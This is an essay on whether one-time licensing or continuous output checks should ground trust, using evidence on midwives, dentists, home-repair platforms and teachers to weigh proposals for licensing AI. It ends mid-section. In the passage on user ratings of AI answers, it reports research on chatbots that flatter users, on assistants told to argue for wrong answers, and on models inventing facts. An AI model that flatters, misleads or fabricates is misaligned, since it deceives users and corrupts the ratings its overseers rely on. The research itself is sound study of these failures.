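# Approving AI Systems Once or Checking Their Outputs Continuously: Lessons from Professional Licensing

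## What a license vouches for

Under professional licensing, a government bars people from a kind of work until they meet certain requirements, usually schooling, an exam and a period of supervised practice. A physician who passes her exams at 28 may still be treating patients at 60, largely on the strength of those exams, and few of her patients will ever ask how her last hundred cases turned out. Since 2023 executives, senators and, more recently, some physicians have proposed a similar approach to artificial intelligence, which would examine a system before its release and then rely on the result. But a developer can alter an AI model a month after testing it. Whether an initial approval can justify lasting trust in such a system depends on why licensing works for people, and on how well it does.

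A *license*, in the strict sense, is legal permission to do a kind of work that the law otherwise forbids. *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), a Brookings commentary by a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), calls licensing "an act of exclusion" and gives as an early example a 1552 English statute that required licenses for alehouses. The license kept other people out of the trade and made the keeper responsible for disorder in the house. *Certification* is a credential that is voluntary or protects only a title, so people without it may still do the work. An *entry credential* is a license, a certification, or any other approval based on evidence from before the work begins. A *pre-deployment approval* is an entry credential that an AI system receives before its release or first use.

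A credential's *scope* is the tasks, settings and version of a system it covers. A license to drive a car, for example, does not cover driving a bus. *Stringency* is how much a licensing rule demands in schooling, exams, experience and fees, and it can differ a good deal between states that license the same trade.

An *output check* examines completed work through review, sampling, complaints, incident reports or measured results. Regulators can combine both kinds of evidence in a *staged license*, which permits more, with lighter review, as checked outputs accumulate. Output checks matter most when performance no longer matches the original exam. *Drift* is a change in a system's performance after approval, caused by a change in the system, its users or its setting. *Capture* occurs when a board or agency serves those it oversees instead of the public.

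### Why licenses exist

The usual economic case for licensing starts with *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which describes a used-car market where sellers know how good their cars are and buyers do not. Because buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, both sell at the same price, and owners of good cars have little reason to accept that price. As good cars leave the market, the average car on offer gets worse, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw.

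In his numerical example, this stops all trade. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, *x*, and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so every car could be sold at a price that leaves both better off. But at a price *p*, only owners who value their cars at *p* or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A buyer values that average car at 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, which is less than the price, so nobody buys. The same is true at every price.

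Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers. Licensing acts before the sale, while guarantees and brand names depend on results after it. A guarantee makes the seller pay if the product fails, and a brand name lets a disappointed customer retaliate by shopping elsewhere. Akerlof gave licensing only a few sentences and did not model it.

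Leland, another economist, did so in 1979. He found that a minimum quality standard raises welfare in a number of cases, though it is not generally the best possible remedy. A small extension of Akerlof's example shows how. Suppose an inspector bars every car with a quality below 2/3. At a price of 2, every owner of a permitted car will sell, the average quality is 4/3, and a buyer values the average car at exactly 2. If buyers have enough money, two-thirds of all the cars are sold, whereas none were sold before.

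By the same arithmetic, a standard can also be too high. If the floor rises to 1, only half the cars qualify. The average permitted car is now better, so buyers will pay up to 2.25, and the owners who still qualify are better off. But the total gain from trade falls from about 0.44 to about 0.38 per car in existence, because the inspector has barred cars that buyers would have bought. Leland finds more generally that a profession that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high.

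Later work weakened the case somewhat. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that markets with hidden quality tend to deteriorate, but found that a minimum standard may or may not be socially desirable, so the lemons problem cannot justify a license by itself. The economist Jonathan Berk and a co-author go further, in work described by Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2018). Berk argues that prices already fall to reflect the presence of charlatans, and that forcing the charlatans out reduces competition and raises prices, which leaves consumers worse off. This is a serious point about financial advisors, his own example, but it is less persuasive where no discount could make up for the harm, as with a fatal surgical error, or where the harm falls on someone who bought nothing.

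*Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing* (Shapiro, 1986) treats licensing as regulation of an input. A license requires a minimum level of training but does not regulate the quality of each piece of work. Training can still help with moral hazard, the temptation to skimp when the client cannot see the effort. The idea is that a well-trained person finds good work easier to do. But the link is indirect, and somebody has to pay for the training. In Shapiro's model, buyers who value quality highly gain at the expense of buyers who do not. Customers who want a simple job done cheaply lose that option and pay for skill they don't need.

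Shapiro finds that licensing may raise total surplus when buyers cannot see how much training a professional has, but when they can see it, licensing makes some people worse off and nobody better off. Certification only informs buyers about training, and professionals may over-invest in credentials to stand out.

Kleiner and Soltas (2022) study occupations that some US states license and others do not. They estimate that buyers' higher willingness to pay offsets 80 percent of the rise in prices, so buyers do seem to value licensing, but by slightly less than it raises prices. Workers bear 70 percent of the cost, and when they are counted too, licensing destroys on average 12 percent of the surplus that an occupation generates. These estimates are weak evidence about physicians, because they cover occupations on which states disagree, and the effects look more favorable where licensing is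 more common.

### Proposals to license AI

The best-known proposal to license AI came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. At a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, he said he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) asked for a little less, saying the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" above a crucial threshold of capabilities. By May 2025 he was telling senators that prior government approval of models would be "disastrous," according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) asked whether clinical AI should have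 a license, as clinicians do. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter have since endorsed the approach. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes a bill in Congress for a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the government stop a release.

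The main objection is that a license protects whoever holds it. The former FCC chairman writes in the Brookings commentary that the more than three million airwave licenses his agency oversaw came to serve the licensees' business interests more than the public. He adds that licensing only the largest models would miss the open ones, which anyone can download and modify, much as pirate radio stations broadcast without permission. He would prefer standards for the effects of all AI systems, enforced by a dedicated regulator. If open models trail the licensed ones by a wide margin, licensing still covers the most dangerous capabilities, but if the gap is small, it only delays their spread to open models.

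### Five conditions for trust at entry

The theory explains why buyers might want an entry credential. It does not explain why anyone should still believe one years later. For that, five things have to be at least roughly true:

1. The exam predicts performance in use.
2. The holder stays much the same after passing.
3. One holder's faults reach only that holder's clients.
4. Someone can find misconduct and punish it.
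5. The examiner is independent of those it examines.

Human professions meet these conditions unevenly, and the records of dentists, teachers and physicians are as relevant here as those of medical software and robotaxis.

A medical board asks a sample of a few hundred questions and infers the rest, which is reasonable because people who can answer them tend to have other abilities that nobody tested. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that AI breaks this correlation between competent-looking output and real competence, because it reduces the effort of producing plausible work faster than the effort of verifying it. The paper is an opinion piece without measurements, but it is easy to imagine a system that passes a licensing exam and then fails at something any human who passed would find trivial. Altman conceded in his testimony that OpenAI could not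 anticipate every use, abuse or failure of its technology. However, an examiner can test an AI system on many thousands of realistic cases, which no human candidate would sit through, so the exam itself could be far better.

After people qualify, they forget things and their knowledge becomes outdated, but mostly this happens slowly, whereas software can change overnight. The same testimony described OpenAI as "continuously updating and improving" its models, and nothing guarantees that an update preserves the tested behavior. Unlike a person, software can also be frozen, so a developer could run the same version unchanged for ten years. Drift could then come only from the users and the setting, but the software would go ten years without improvements, including safety fixes.

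A careless dentist injures only that dentist's patients, so a board can admit a few bad dentists without causing a national disaster. According to CHLPI, a health-law center at Harvard, the clinical proposal would give a developer one license for its base model. Every copy would share the same faults, so a single mistaken approval would affect all the model's patients at once. Some harms would also reach people who aren't clients. Solender reports that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the senators behind the monitoring bill, cite swarms of AI agents that hacked into public websites. Uniformity does help with repairs, because one patch can correct every copy, whereas a board can't quickly retrain every dentist in a state.

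The threat of losing a valuable license ought to keep its holder honest, but boards may not use that threat much. Licensing agencies are usually keener to prosecute unlicensed practitioners than to discipline licensed ones, according to Econlib, an economics library with a free-market bent. An AI system has no career to lose, so any penalty has to fall on a company or a person. The clinical proposal, in Penn LDI's summary, would hold the supervising clinician and institution liable at first and shift liability to developers as the system gains autonomy. Hawley wants to make technology firms liable for attacks by their agents, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, which Altman gave as one reason for offering OpenAI's models that way. This could make misconduct easier to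 find than it is with people, but the company would hold the evidence against itself.

A license's value also depends on who runs the exam. Akerlof warned that the institutions that cure uncertainty about quality can concentrate power, and Leland's result about self-set standards gives a reason to worry when members of a profession write its exam. With the most advanced AI, much of the expertise needed to test a model is in the companies that build it. According to Stan, the main dispute over the Senate draft in September 2026 was about who should run the safety tests. The US government was by then reviewing some models before release, but companies took part voluntarily and the White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Outsiders therefore had little means of judging how independent the review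 was. An examiner too close to the leading companies could pass their models too easily, or set requirements that only those companies can afford to meet. Critics have already argued that the regulation OpenAI and Anthropic support would hold back smaller rivals.

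## Midwives and dentists: measuring what licensing does to quality

The strongest evidence that licensing can protect the public comes from midwives. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) estimate that maternal deaths fell by 7 to 8 percent when American states began to license midwives between 1900 and 1940. Studies of stricter rules in occupations that were already licensed, the best known of which concerns dentists, have mostly found no such gain.

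Around 1900 most American women gave birth at home, about half of them with a doctor and most of the rest with a midwife. In the study's data, which run to 1940, roughly 650 mothers died for every 100,000 live births. The leading cause was puerperal fever, an infection of the reproductive tract that attendants often spread with their hands. Doctors blamed midwives for it, but studies from the period found higher death rates among mothers attended by doctors than among those attended by trained midwives. Doctors used forceps too readily and often came from treating patients with infectious diseases. They presumably also took more of the difficult cases, which would make their care look worse than it was. Still, most states already licensed physicians and only eight licensed midwives, so a license did not guarantee the safer attendant.

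Between 1900 and 1940, 22 more states and at least a dozen municipalities began to license midwives, and their requirements varied widely. Mississippi required no exam or schooling and judged applicants on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor to difficult cases. In California, Washington and Wisconsin, an applicant needed a diploma from an approved midwifery school and also had to pass an exam set by the state medical board. One Wisconsin exam had twelve questions, including one about the symptoms of kidney trouble in pregnancy. Many states also restricted what licensed midwives could do. Seven banned them from using forceps or giving drugs, and New Jersey and Washington required them to call a physician if the labor became abnormal.

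### Comparing states before and after

The study compares the change in maternal deaths in states that adopted a license with the change over the same years in states that did not. Maternal deaths changed everywhere in these decades, so a before-and-after comparison within one state would attribute to the license the effects of everything else that happened there. Comparing only states that had a license with states that did not would mix the license's effect with other differences between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deaths fall from 700 to 600 per 100,000 births in a state that adopts a license, and from 700 to 650 in a state that does not. The second state shows roughly what would have happened in the first without the license. The estimated effect of the license is therefore the difference between 650 and 600, a reduction of about 8 percent.

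Anderson and colleagues do this for all the available states and years at once, with a regression of this form:

ln(*M*) = *b* × *L* + state effect + year effect + controls

Here *M* is a state's maternal deaths per 100,000 live births in a given year, and *L* is 1 if the state required a license and 0 if it did not. The state effect accounts for permanent differences between states, and the year effect accounts for whatever affected the whole country at once, such as the arrival of sulfa drugs in 1937. The coefficient *b* measures the change that came with the license. In the simplest version it is −0.076, or about 7 percent fewer deaths.

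The method assumes that without the license, deaths in the adopting states would have followed the same path as deaths elsewhere. The researchers could not observe that path, so they looked for signs that it differed. They controlled for the number of physicians, the makeup of the population, the licensing rules for doctors and nurses, women's suffrage, and spending under a 1921 federal law that paid for midwife training and clinics. They used typhoid deaths as a proxy for bad water and a form of tuberculosis as a proxy for bad milk. They also let each state have its own long-run trend. The coefficient stayed between −0.075 and −0.080 throughout. Deaths also did not begin to fall before the laws passed, as they might have if a broader health campaign had come first.

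States adopted licenses at different times, so the method partly compares late adopters with states that already had a license. This can distort the estimate when an effect grows over time. The effect here seems to have grown from 6 or 7 percent in the first two years to 8 percent or more after five, which would tend to make the estimate understate the license's effect.

A bigger worry is that knowledge of germs was spreading in the same period. If antiseptic methods also spread faster in the states that licensed midwives, the license would get undeserved credit. But other deaths from infection should then have fallen too. The researchers therefore ran falsification tests, which look for an effect where the license could not have caused one. They examined deaths from sepsis (bacterial infection) unrelated to childbirth, and deaths from tetanus, which can follow unsterile surgery. Neither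 showed a statistically significant fall. The tetanus result is more informative because its margin of error just about excludes a fall of 7 percent, while the margin for sepsis includes one.

Attendants also had a motive to record maternal deaths under other causes, since a doctor or midwife could expect blame when a patient died of puerperal fever. If licensing had encouraged this, deaths attributed to peritonitis, kidney inflammation or unknown causes should have risen, but they did not. City records from 1900 to 1917 provide another check because some cities adopted licenses before their states did. These records show a reduction of 6.7 percent when the analysis allows each city its own trend, though the evidence is statistically weaker. Without those trends, the reduction is around 20 percent, probably because the adopting cities were already improving faster than the rest.

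The reduction also appears only in states with relatively large Black populations, where mothers relied more on midwives. In those states it was about 9 percent.

The size of the effect in later years is harder to explain. Midwives attended about 40 percent of births before the First World War, so a 7 percent fall in all maternal deaths implies a fall of about 18 percent among their own clients. By 1935 they attended 13 percent at most, but the estimated effect for the years after 1919 is only modestly smaller than for the years before. At the 1935 share, licensing would have had to prevent nearly half the deaths among midwives' clients. This is an upper bound, because the share was higher in the 1920s. A Swedish study that the paper cites found an effect of that size on some causes of death when trained midwives replaced untrained attendants. That would still be a large effect for a license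 that in several states required little more than lessons in cleanliness.

Researchers seldom get such a clear view of what a license does. Nobody had regulated midwives in these states before, so the comparison is between a license and no license. One person attended each birth and was solely responsible for it, and the mother's survival depended heavily on what that person did over a few hours. In a modern hospital, many licensed specialists treat the same patient, so it is hard to trace the outcome to the rules for any one of them.

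### Supervision and supply

The midwife licenses involved supervision as well as permission to practice. From 1907, New York City required applicants to attend at least 20 deliveries under a physician's supervision and, once licensed, to keep their homes and equipment open to inspection at all times. South Carolina gave a permit only after a public health nurse had watched the applicant at four deliveries and found that she followed instructions. Supervision could also exist without a license. North Carolina did not require one until 1935, but an official who trained midwives there in the 1920s repeatedly told them they would be prosecuted if they performed vaginal examinations.

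The regression represents the whole law with a single variable, which changes from zero to one when the law takes effect, so it cannot separate the effect of the exam from that of inspections. The paper contains some indirect evidence that supervision mattered. In towns and cities, where by many accounts officials enforced the laws more strictly, maternal deaths fell by about 9 percent. In rural areas, the estimated drop is less than 4 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Enforcement may not fully explain the difference, since city midwives could also reach a doctor sooner.

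In eight of the 18 states with death records from both before and after the law, a midwife could qualify with basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer. Even these light licenses came with about 5 percent fewer deaths. States that added an exam did no better, although the estimate is too rough to exclude a moderate benefit. States that required graduation from a midwifery school may have done considerably better, but that estimate is rough too. Deaths from puerperal fever fell by about 8 percent and deaths from other causes by about 7 percent, so midwives seem to have learned both to keep clean and to recognize when they needed a doctor. The study is therefore good evidence for combining instruction, limits on practice and some inspection, but much weaker evidence for trusting someone because she once passed an exam.

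Licensing could also have hurt mothers by driving midwives out of work and leaving some women with worse help or none. Census records show no sign of this among professional midwives. Their estimated number rose by 11.6 per 100,000 women of childbearing age, compared with an average of 74, but the increase is not statistically significant. The census mostly missed the relatives and neighbors who attended one or two births a year, so the effect on the total supply of help is unknown.

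### Stricter licenses for dentists

States have licensed dentists for more than a century, so a study of modern dentistry can only compare stricter licenses with laxer ones. Kleiner and Kudrle (2000) made this comparison in *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes*, using data on the teeth of new Air Force recruits. The recruits came from all over the country, and their teeth reflected years of care or neglect in the states where they had lived.

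NBER's *Tough Licensing of Dentists Does Not Improve Dental Health* (1997), a summary of the working-paper version, explains how the two economists graded how strict each state's licensing was. On average, about 85 percent of candidates passed a state's dental exam. The economists classified a state as heavily regulated if fewer than 80 percent passed and it had no arrangement for accepting dentists licensed elsewhere, and as lightly regulated if more than 90 percent passed and it had such an arrangement.

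Recruits from the strict states had no better teeth than recruits from the lax ones. But moving from the lightest regulation to the heaviest raised the price of dental services by 14 to 16 percent, and dentists in the strict states earned 10 percent more. Kleiner and Kudrle also found no sign that stricter regulation reduced complaints against dentists or malpractice premiums.

This result is less secure than the one for midwives. The study compares different states rather than the same states before and after a change, so lasting differences in diet, income or water could hide an effect. A low pass rate can also reflect weak candidates rather than a hard exam. Refusing dentists from other states is an odd measure of quality, because it keeps out people who have already passed an exam elsewhere. That could easily raise prices, but it seems unlikely to improve dental health.

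The price increase may explain part of the missing health benefit. If a strict exam produces better dentists but families visit them less often because they charge more, the two effects could cancel out and leave dental health unchanged. A patient choosing a dentist might still value the license, but a health department would have little reason to.

Anderson and colleagues similarly point out that introducing regulation may have quite a different effect from adjusting existing rules. Two modern studies they cite fit this view. One found that forbidding nurse practitioners to prescribe controlled drugs did not affect infant deaths. The other found that requiring physicians to supervise certified nurse-midwives did not affect birth weight, the length of pregnancy or injuries at birth. In the used-car example, too, the benefit came from the first standard, and a higher one undid some of it.

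Midwife licensing had another advantage besides being the occupation's first license. Officials in 1920 knew of several simple habits that would save lives, such as washing hands, avoiding forceps and calling a doctor in time, and many midwives had never learned them. A first license for an occupation without such obvious faults might do very little. Many uses of AI have no license today, so a first one could in principle bring a gain like the one from licensing midwives, but only if the examiner knew which faults cause the most harm, and how to correct them, about as well as those health officials did.

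### Counting the other studies

Most of the remaining literature resembles the dentist study more than the midwife study. A report from the Obama administration, quoted by the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only 2 of 12 studies. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University reviewed 19 studies, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity (2020). Of these, 3 found benefits for consumers, 4 found harm, and 12 were unclear, mixed or neutral. The longest list comes from the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against licensing. Of its 29 entries, 5 are positive, 3 are negative, 12 show no effect and 9 are mixed.

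The lists overlap, and critics of licensing did much of the counting. The Institute for Justice counts the midwife study as a positive result, but two of the entries that show no effect are its own research. The institute's *Prior Research Findings* describes one of these, in which judges scored flower arrangements by licensed florists from Louisiana and unlicensed ones from Texas and found no difference in quality. Few people would have expected a license to matter much for flower arranging, and the result has no bearing on surgery. Eight other entries concern teachers, and three of the five positive ones concern real estate agents or brokers.

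Counting results in this way also treats "no effect" as a finding when it may only mean that the data were too noisy to show one. In the simplest version of the midwife regression, the estimate was just over twice its standard error, the usual measure of statistical noise. If the noise had been slightly greater, that version would have counted as "no effect" even with the same number of lives saved. A small study of a rare harm could easily miss a benefit of 7 percent.

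Academic reviewers do not seem much more favorable, though. Kleiner's *The influence of occupational licensing and regulation*, published by IZA World of Labor, finds little evidence that licensing improves quality, health or safety in developed countries. The Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, recommends a newer review by Janna Johnson, published in that journal in early 2026, as a starting point on the trade-offs. Miron (2026), in *Freeing Workers to Work*, cites Johnson's review as evidence against the claim that licensing keeps out low-quality providers, but his reading is not neutral because he writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

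Licensing's effect on quality is hard to measure partly because few occupations have an outcome as clear as a mother's death. Kleiner's *A License for Protection* (2006) used complaints and malpractice insurance premiums instead. Wisconsin licensed physical therapists, respiratory care providers and physician's assistants while Minnesota only certified them, but Wisconsin did not have fewer complaints about them, relative to complaints about physicians. Insurers quoted occupational therapists the same premiums whether or not their state required a license. But a licensing board gives unhappy clients somewhere to complain, so complaints can rise even as the work improves. And where lawsuits are rare, insurers have little reason to adjust premiums for small differences in skill.

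Customer ratings are plentiful, and researchers have used them to study several trades, including home repair. The Institute for Justice used Yelp ratings to make nine comparisons between states with heavier and lighter licensing burdens. Seven showed no significant difference in quality, and the other two favored the states with lighter burdens. But a customer who can judge a haircut usually can't tell whether the scissors were clean, so these ratings can miss differences in hygiene.

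Uber's records come closer to measuring the work because they include data on how each driver drives. CLEAR's *Research*, a notice from an association of licensing regulators, describes a study that used these data after Houston stopped requiring Uber drivers to hold a license. The app assigned drivers largely by proximity, so passengers could not simply choose the better ones. Drivers who started after the change were indistinguishable from those who had held a license in their ratings and their driving.

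Even a good measure of quality can miss the people whom licensing prices out. The Institute for Justice's *Steep Consumer and Economic Costs With Limited Benefits* cites research that linked some kinds of child care licensing to better centers in richer areas and fewer centers in poorer ones. A study that rated only the centers still open could show an improvement in quality because its data would leave out families without a center nearby.

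## Home repair: licenses against customer reviews

A homeowner choosing a plumber online can often see both a license, which the plumber earned before starting work, and reviews from earlier customers. The reviews check the plumber's output, but the reviewers are amateurs. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) uses records from a large US home-services platform to examine whether customers act on licenses or reviews, and whether stricter licensing rules make customers more satisfied.

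The records cover more than a million requests from 2015, in hundreds of categories. A customer describes a job, and a limited number of professionals pay a fee to bid on it. The customer sees the price of each bid, the bidder's star rating, the number of reviews and past hires, and sometimes a badge confirming a license. In a 2019 draft of the study, about 12 percent of bids came with a badge and about 7 percent led to a hire.

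### When the badge appears

The study compares bids that the same professional made just before and just after a license badge appeared. Comparing bidders who have a badge with bidders who don't would be misleading, because people who upload a license may also do better work or write better bids. After a professional uploads proof of a license, the platform checks it against state databases, usually within a few days, and only then displays the badge. Employees told the researchers that the length of the wait did not depend on the professional. The professional is therefore licensed in both sets of bids, and the main difference is whether customers can see the badge.

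Farronato and colleagues estimated, in the 2019 draft, a regression of roughly this form:

hired = *b*(*t*) + upload effect + professional effect + request effect

Here *hired* is 1 if the bid won the job and 0 otherwise, and *t* is the number of weeks between the bid and the badge's appearance. The upload effect separates the effect of submitting a license from the effect of displaying it. The professional and request effects remove differences between bidders and between jobs, much as the state and year effects do for states and years in the midwife study. If customers valued the badge, *b*(*t*) would jump at *t* = 0.

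The researchers found no detectable jump. Professionals did not change their prices around that date, so a price increase was not masking an effect of the badge. But the margin of error was wide enough to allow a sizable effect, so they also ran six regressions on 2.6 million bids, controlling for price and reputation. The estimated effect of the badge ranged from −0.3 to +1.2 percentage points, and none of the six estimates was significant at the 5 percent level.

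They took one of the higher estimates, 1.1 percentage points, and calculated that the badge would be worth about as much as cutting a $200 bid to $195 or raising a rating by 0.03 of a star. The badge may matter more than these comparisons suggest. Only 7 percent of bids succeed, so an extra 1.1 points would mean about a sixth more jobs. The equivalent price cut is small partly because customers in that regression react very strongly to price.

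The same method gave a different result for a professional's first review. In the 2019 draft, the chance of winning a job rose by 10 percentage points after that review. In the appendix to the published version, Farronato and colleagues show a smaller rise of a few points, which is still large for people whose chance had been close to zero. The rise came from first reviews with four or five stars. The few poor first reviews had no detectable effect, perhaps because a newcomer's chance was already too low to fall much.

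This evidence is somewhat weaker than the evidence on badges because reviews do not arrive at random. Hiring had already begun to rise in the week before the first review. The researchers suspected that some customers took several days to choose and saw the review before deciding. When the researchers instead measured time from the customer's first message, much of the early rise disappeared, but the jump at the first review remained. The first review also mattered less for jobs likely to cost over $500 than for jobs under $200, so customers may rely less on one stranger's opinion when more money is at stake. They did not turn to the badge instead, since it had no detectable effect on expensive jobs.

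The researchers also surveyed about 5,200 people who had hired someone for home improvement in the past year, many of whom had found that person through friends rather than a website. Half mentioned price among their top three reasons for choosing that person, and fewer than 1 percent mentioned a license. Although 61 percent knew that the person they hired was licensed, most of them found out only when they signed the contract. Thirty-seven percent of respondents were not sure whether the law required a license for the job.

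Customers who ignore the badge may still rely on licensing. NBER's *Consumers Value Reviews and Prices More Than They Do Licenses* (2020), a summary of the working paper, notes that they may believe every bidder complies with state rules. Someone who assumes all plumbers are licensed learns nothing from a badge. The survey gives this reading some support, because 53 percent of respondents favored requiring a license for the work and only 16 percent opposed it.

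The published version also reports "some evidence" that customers treat licenses and reviews as substitutes. If they do, a first review should help a professional with a badge less than one without, and a badge should help newcomers most. The appendix tests the second prediction and finds no clear difference in the badge's effect between professionals with and without a previous hire, though the estimates are noisy. Milton Friedman and Shapiro had both argued that good feedback from customers could reduce the need for licensing. The platform's customers behave somewhat as if reviews had reduced that need, but they could be wrong about what they can learn from reviews.

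### Stricter rules across states

Licensing could improve the work even if no customer looked at the badge showing that a worker is licensed. To test this, Farronato and colleagues scored the stringency of each state's rules for each occupation, combining fees, exams, minimum age, schooling and experience. Oregon's rules for masons were about average and required $385 in fees, 16 hours of classes and one exam. Connecticut's rules for electricians were one standard deviation stricter, requiring $705 in fees, three exams and two years of experience. Massachusetts's rules for painting contractors were one standard deviation laxer and required only a $250 fee.

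The researchers then compared similar jobs under stricter and laxer rules, allowing for differences between zip codes, kinds of service and months. In the 2019 draft, where rules were one standard deviation stricter, jobs received 2.4 percent fewer quotes and customers paid 2.5 percent more. For jobs likely to cost more than $1,000, prices were about 17 percent higher. Customers did not post more requests in the strictly licensed trades, as they might have if the rules had made them more confident. Research on another home-services platform, described by the Cato Institute, found that licensing reduced matches between customers and providers.

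Stricter rules did not detectably improve customer satisfaction. About 48 percent of hires ended in a five-star review. In the draft's most precise estimates, the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in strictness on that share was zero, give or take about 0.4 percentage points. Customers in strictly regulated trades were, if anything, slightly less likely to use the platform again.

As in the dentist study, prices were higher without a visible gain in quality. Other differences between states could again distort the comparison. For example, a state might have strict rules for a trade because jobs there are harder, which would also raise prices. The researchers reduced this problem by controlling for customers' detailed answers about each job, and the results barely changed.

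Both measures of satisfaction are also rough. A customer who leaves no review counts the same as one who leaves a bad review. A customer who is happy with a plumber may phone that plumber directly next time and so appear in the platform's records as a lost customer.

### Faults that customers can't see

Home repairs can leave hidden faults that are more dangerous than a barber's dirty scissors, such as a loose connection behind a wall that starts a fire three years later. Farronato and colleagues give the example of a roofer who ignores basic safety measures, which the customer may discover only when it is too late to leave a review. They also acknowledge that their study may lack the statistical power to detect very rare but costly mistakes.

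A calculation with invented numbers shows how large this gap could be. Suppose one electrical job in 1,000 eventually causes a fire under lax rules, and one in 2,000 under strict rules. The strict rules would prevent half the fires, which could easily justify a price increase of 2.5 percent. But even if the electrician immediately lost a five-star review for every fire, the share of such reviews would change by only 0.05 percentage points. The study's margin of error is about eight times as large. Electricians account for about an eighth of the requests in this part of the study, while landscapers, whose work is mostly visible, account for about a quarter.

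So the study is good evidence that stricter licenses do not make customers more satisfied with painting or landscaping, but it provides little evidence about whether they prevent fires. More reviews would not settle that question, but a different output check could, such as having a building inspector examine the wiring before it is covered. Licenses may not prevent fires either, because an exam may predict who will leave a connection loose as poorly as it predicts who will satisfy customers.

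### User ratings of AI answers

People also rate AI answers, by clicking a thumbs-up or choosing the better of two replies. Developers use these ratings to compare and train models, so a model can learn to give answers that users like, whether or not they are correct. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its chatbot too flattering.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether users' approval tracks accuracy. They compared four versions of the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to be "objective" and put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to flatter users mildly and one to flatter them heavily, while a baseline had no special instructions. On a set of factual questions where a user kept pressing the model to change its answer, the objective version was right 81.9 percent of the time, the baseline 59.6 percent and the heavily flattering version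 8.7 percent.

About 400 people then used one of these versions to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others. Their ratings of the baseline and the heavy flatterer did not differ significantly, despite the large gap in accuracy under pressure. However, participants were not rating the factual answers that Naveed and Fain had used to measure accuracy, and their final emails were no better with the objective version, so they may have lost little by preferring a more pleasant assistant.

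An experiment on AI advice comes closer to the problem of hidden wiring. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes how people answered difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without that feedback, they followed the reliable assistant 38 percent of the time and the unreliable one 48 percent. The experiment used questions that people find hard and told some assistants to mislead, so these rates would not carry over to ordinary use. But it shows that people can learn whom to trust if they find out who was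 right, and that conversation alone may not teach them.

Users could check whether an answer's citations support its claims, but they often don't. *Search Arena* (2025), an analysis of users' votes on answers from AI models that search the web, found that citations raised an answer's appeal by 0.29 on the study's scale when they supported a claim and by 0.27 when they were irrelevant. Users of *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, did prefer citations that supported the claims. Perhaps people who ask about research papers are more willing or able to check citations.

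Users notice some errors. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants found genuine answers more satisfying than ones the AI had made up, in all five experimental conditions. Which errors users notice probably depends on what they already know. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a fact-check of 50 conversations, in which an expert on Italian comics tested a model until it invented something. Another user dismissed correct answers about vaccine safety as propaganda, and two people chose the reply with the most mistakes.

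AI developers do have one advantage over the home-repair platform, which is that they can collect more ratings. With a hundred million ratings, a developer could detect a fault that occurs in one conversation in 100,000, as long as the affected users can recognize it. Users can usually tell when computer code won't run, but many can't recognize a wrong drug dose or an invented legal precedent, so for those faults an expert has to check a sample of the answers.

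## Teachers: certificates against classroom results

American students take standardized tests in math and reading every year from grade three through grade eight, which gives schools a less subjective check on teachers' work than customer reviews would. The tests can show that a popular teacher's students learned very little. In the 2000s some economists proposed judging teachers mainly by these results instead of by the credentials they earned before they started teaching, and by 2017 most states had adopted some version of the idea.

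A teaching certificate is a license, despite its name, because state law requires it. Candidates traditionally earned one by studying full-time for a year or two in an approved program. New York City could not find enough people who had done this. Of the more than 50,000 teachers it hired between 1999 and 2005, 46 percent had a regular certificate, 34 percent had none, and 20 percent came through alternative routes. Most of these alternative-route teachers were Teaching Fellows, who trained for seven weeks in the summer before they started and took education courses at night.

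Kane, Rockoff and Staiger (2008), in *What does certification tell us about teacher effectiveness*, compared the test scores of these teachers' students. Among students with similar earlier scores and backgrounds, the average for each group of teachers was within about 0.03 standard deviations of the average for certified teachers, in both math and reading. (A gain of one standard deviation would take a student from the middle of the city's distribution to about the 84th percentile.) Before that adjustment, students of uncertified teachers scored 0.13 standard deviations lower in math than students of certified ones, but uncertified teachers tended to work in schools where students were already behind.

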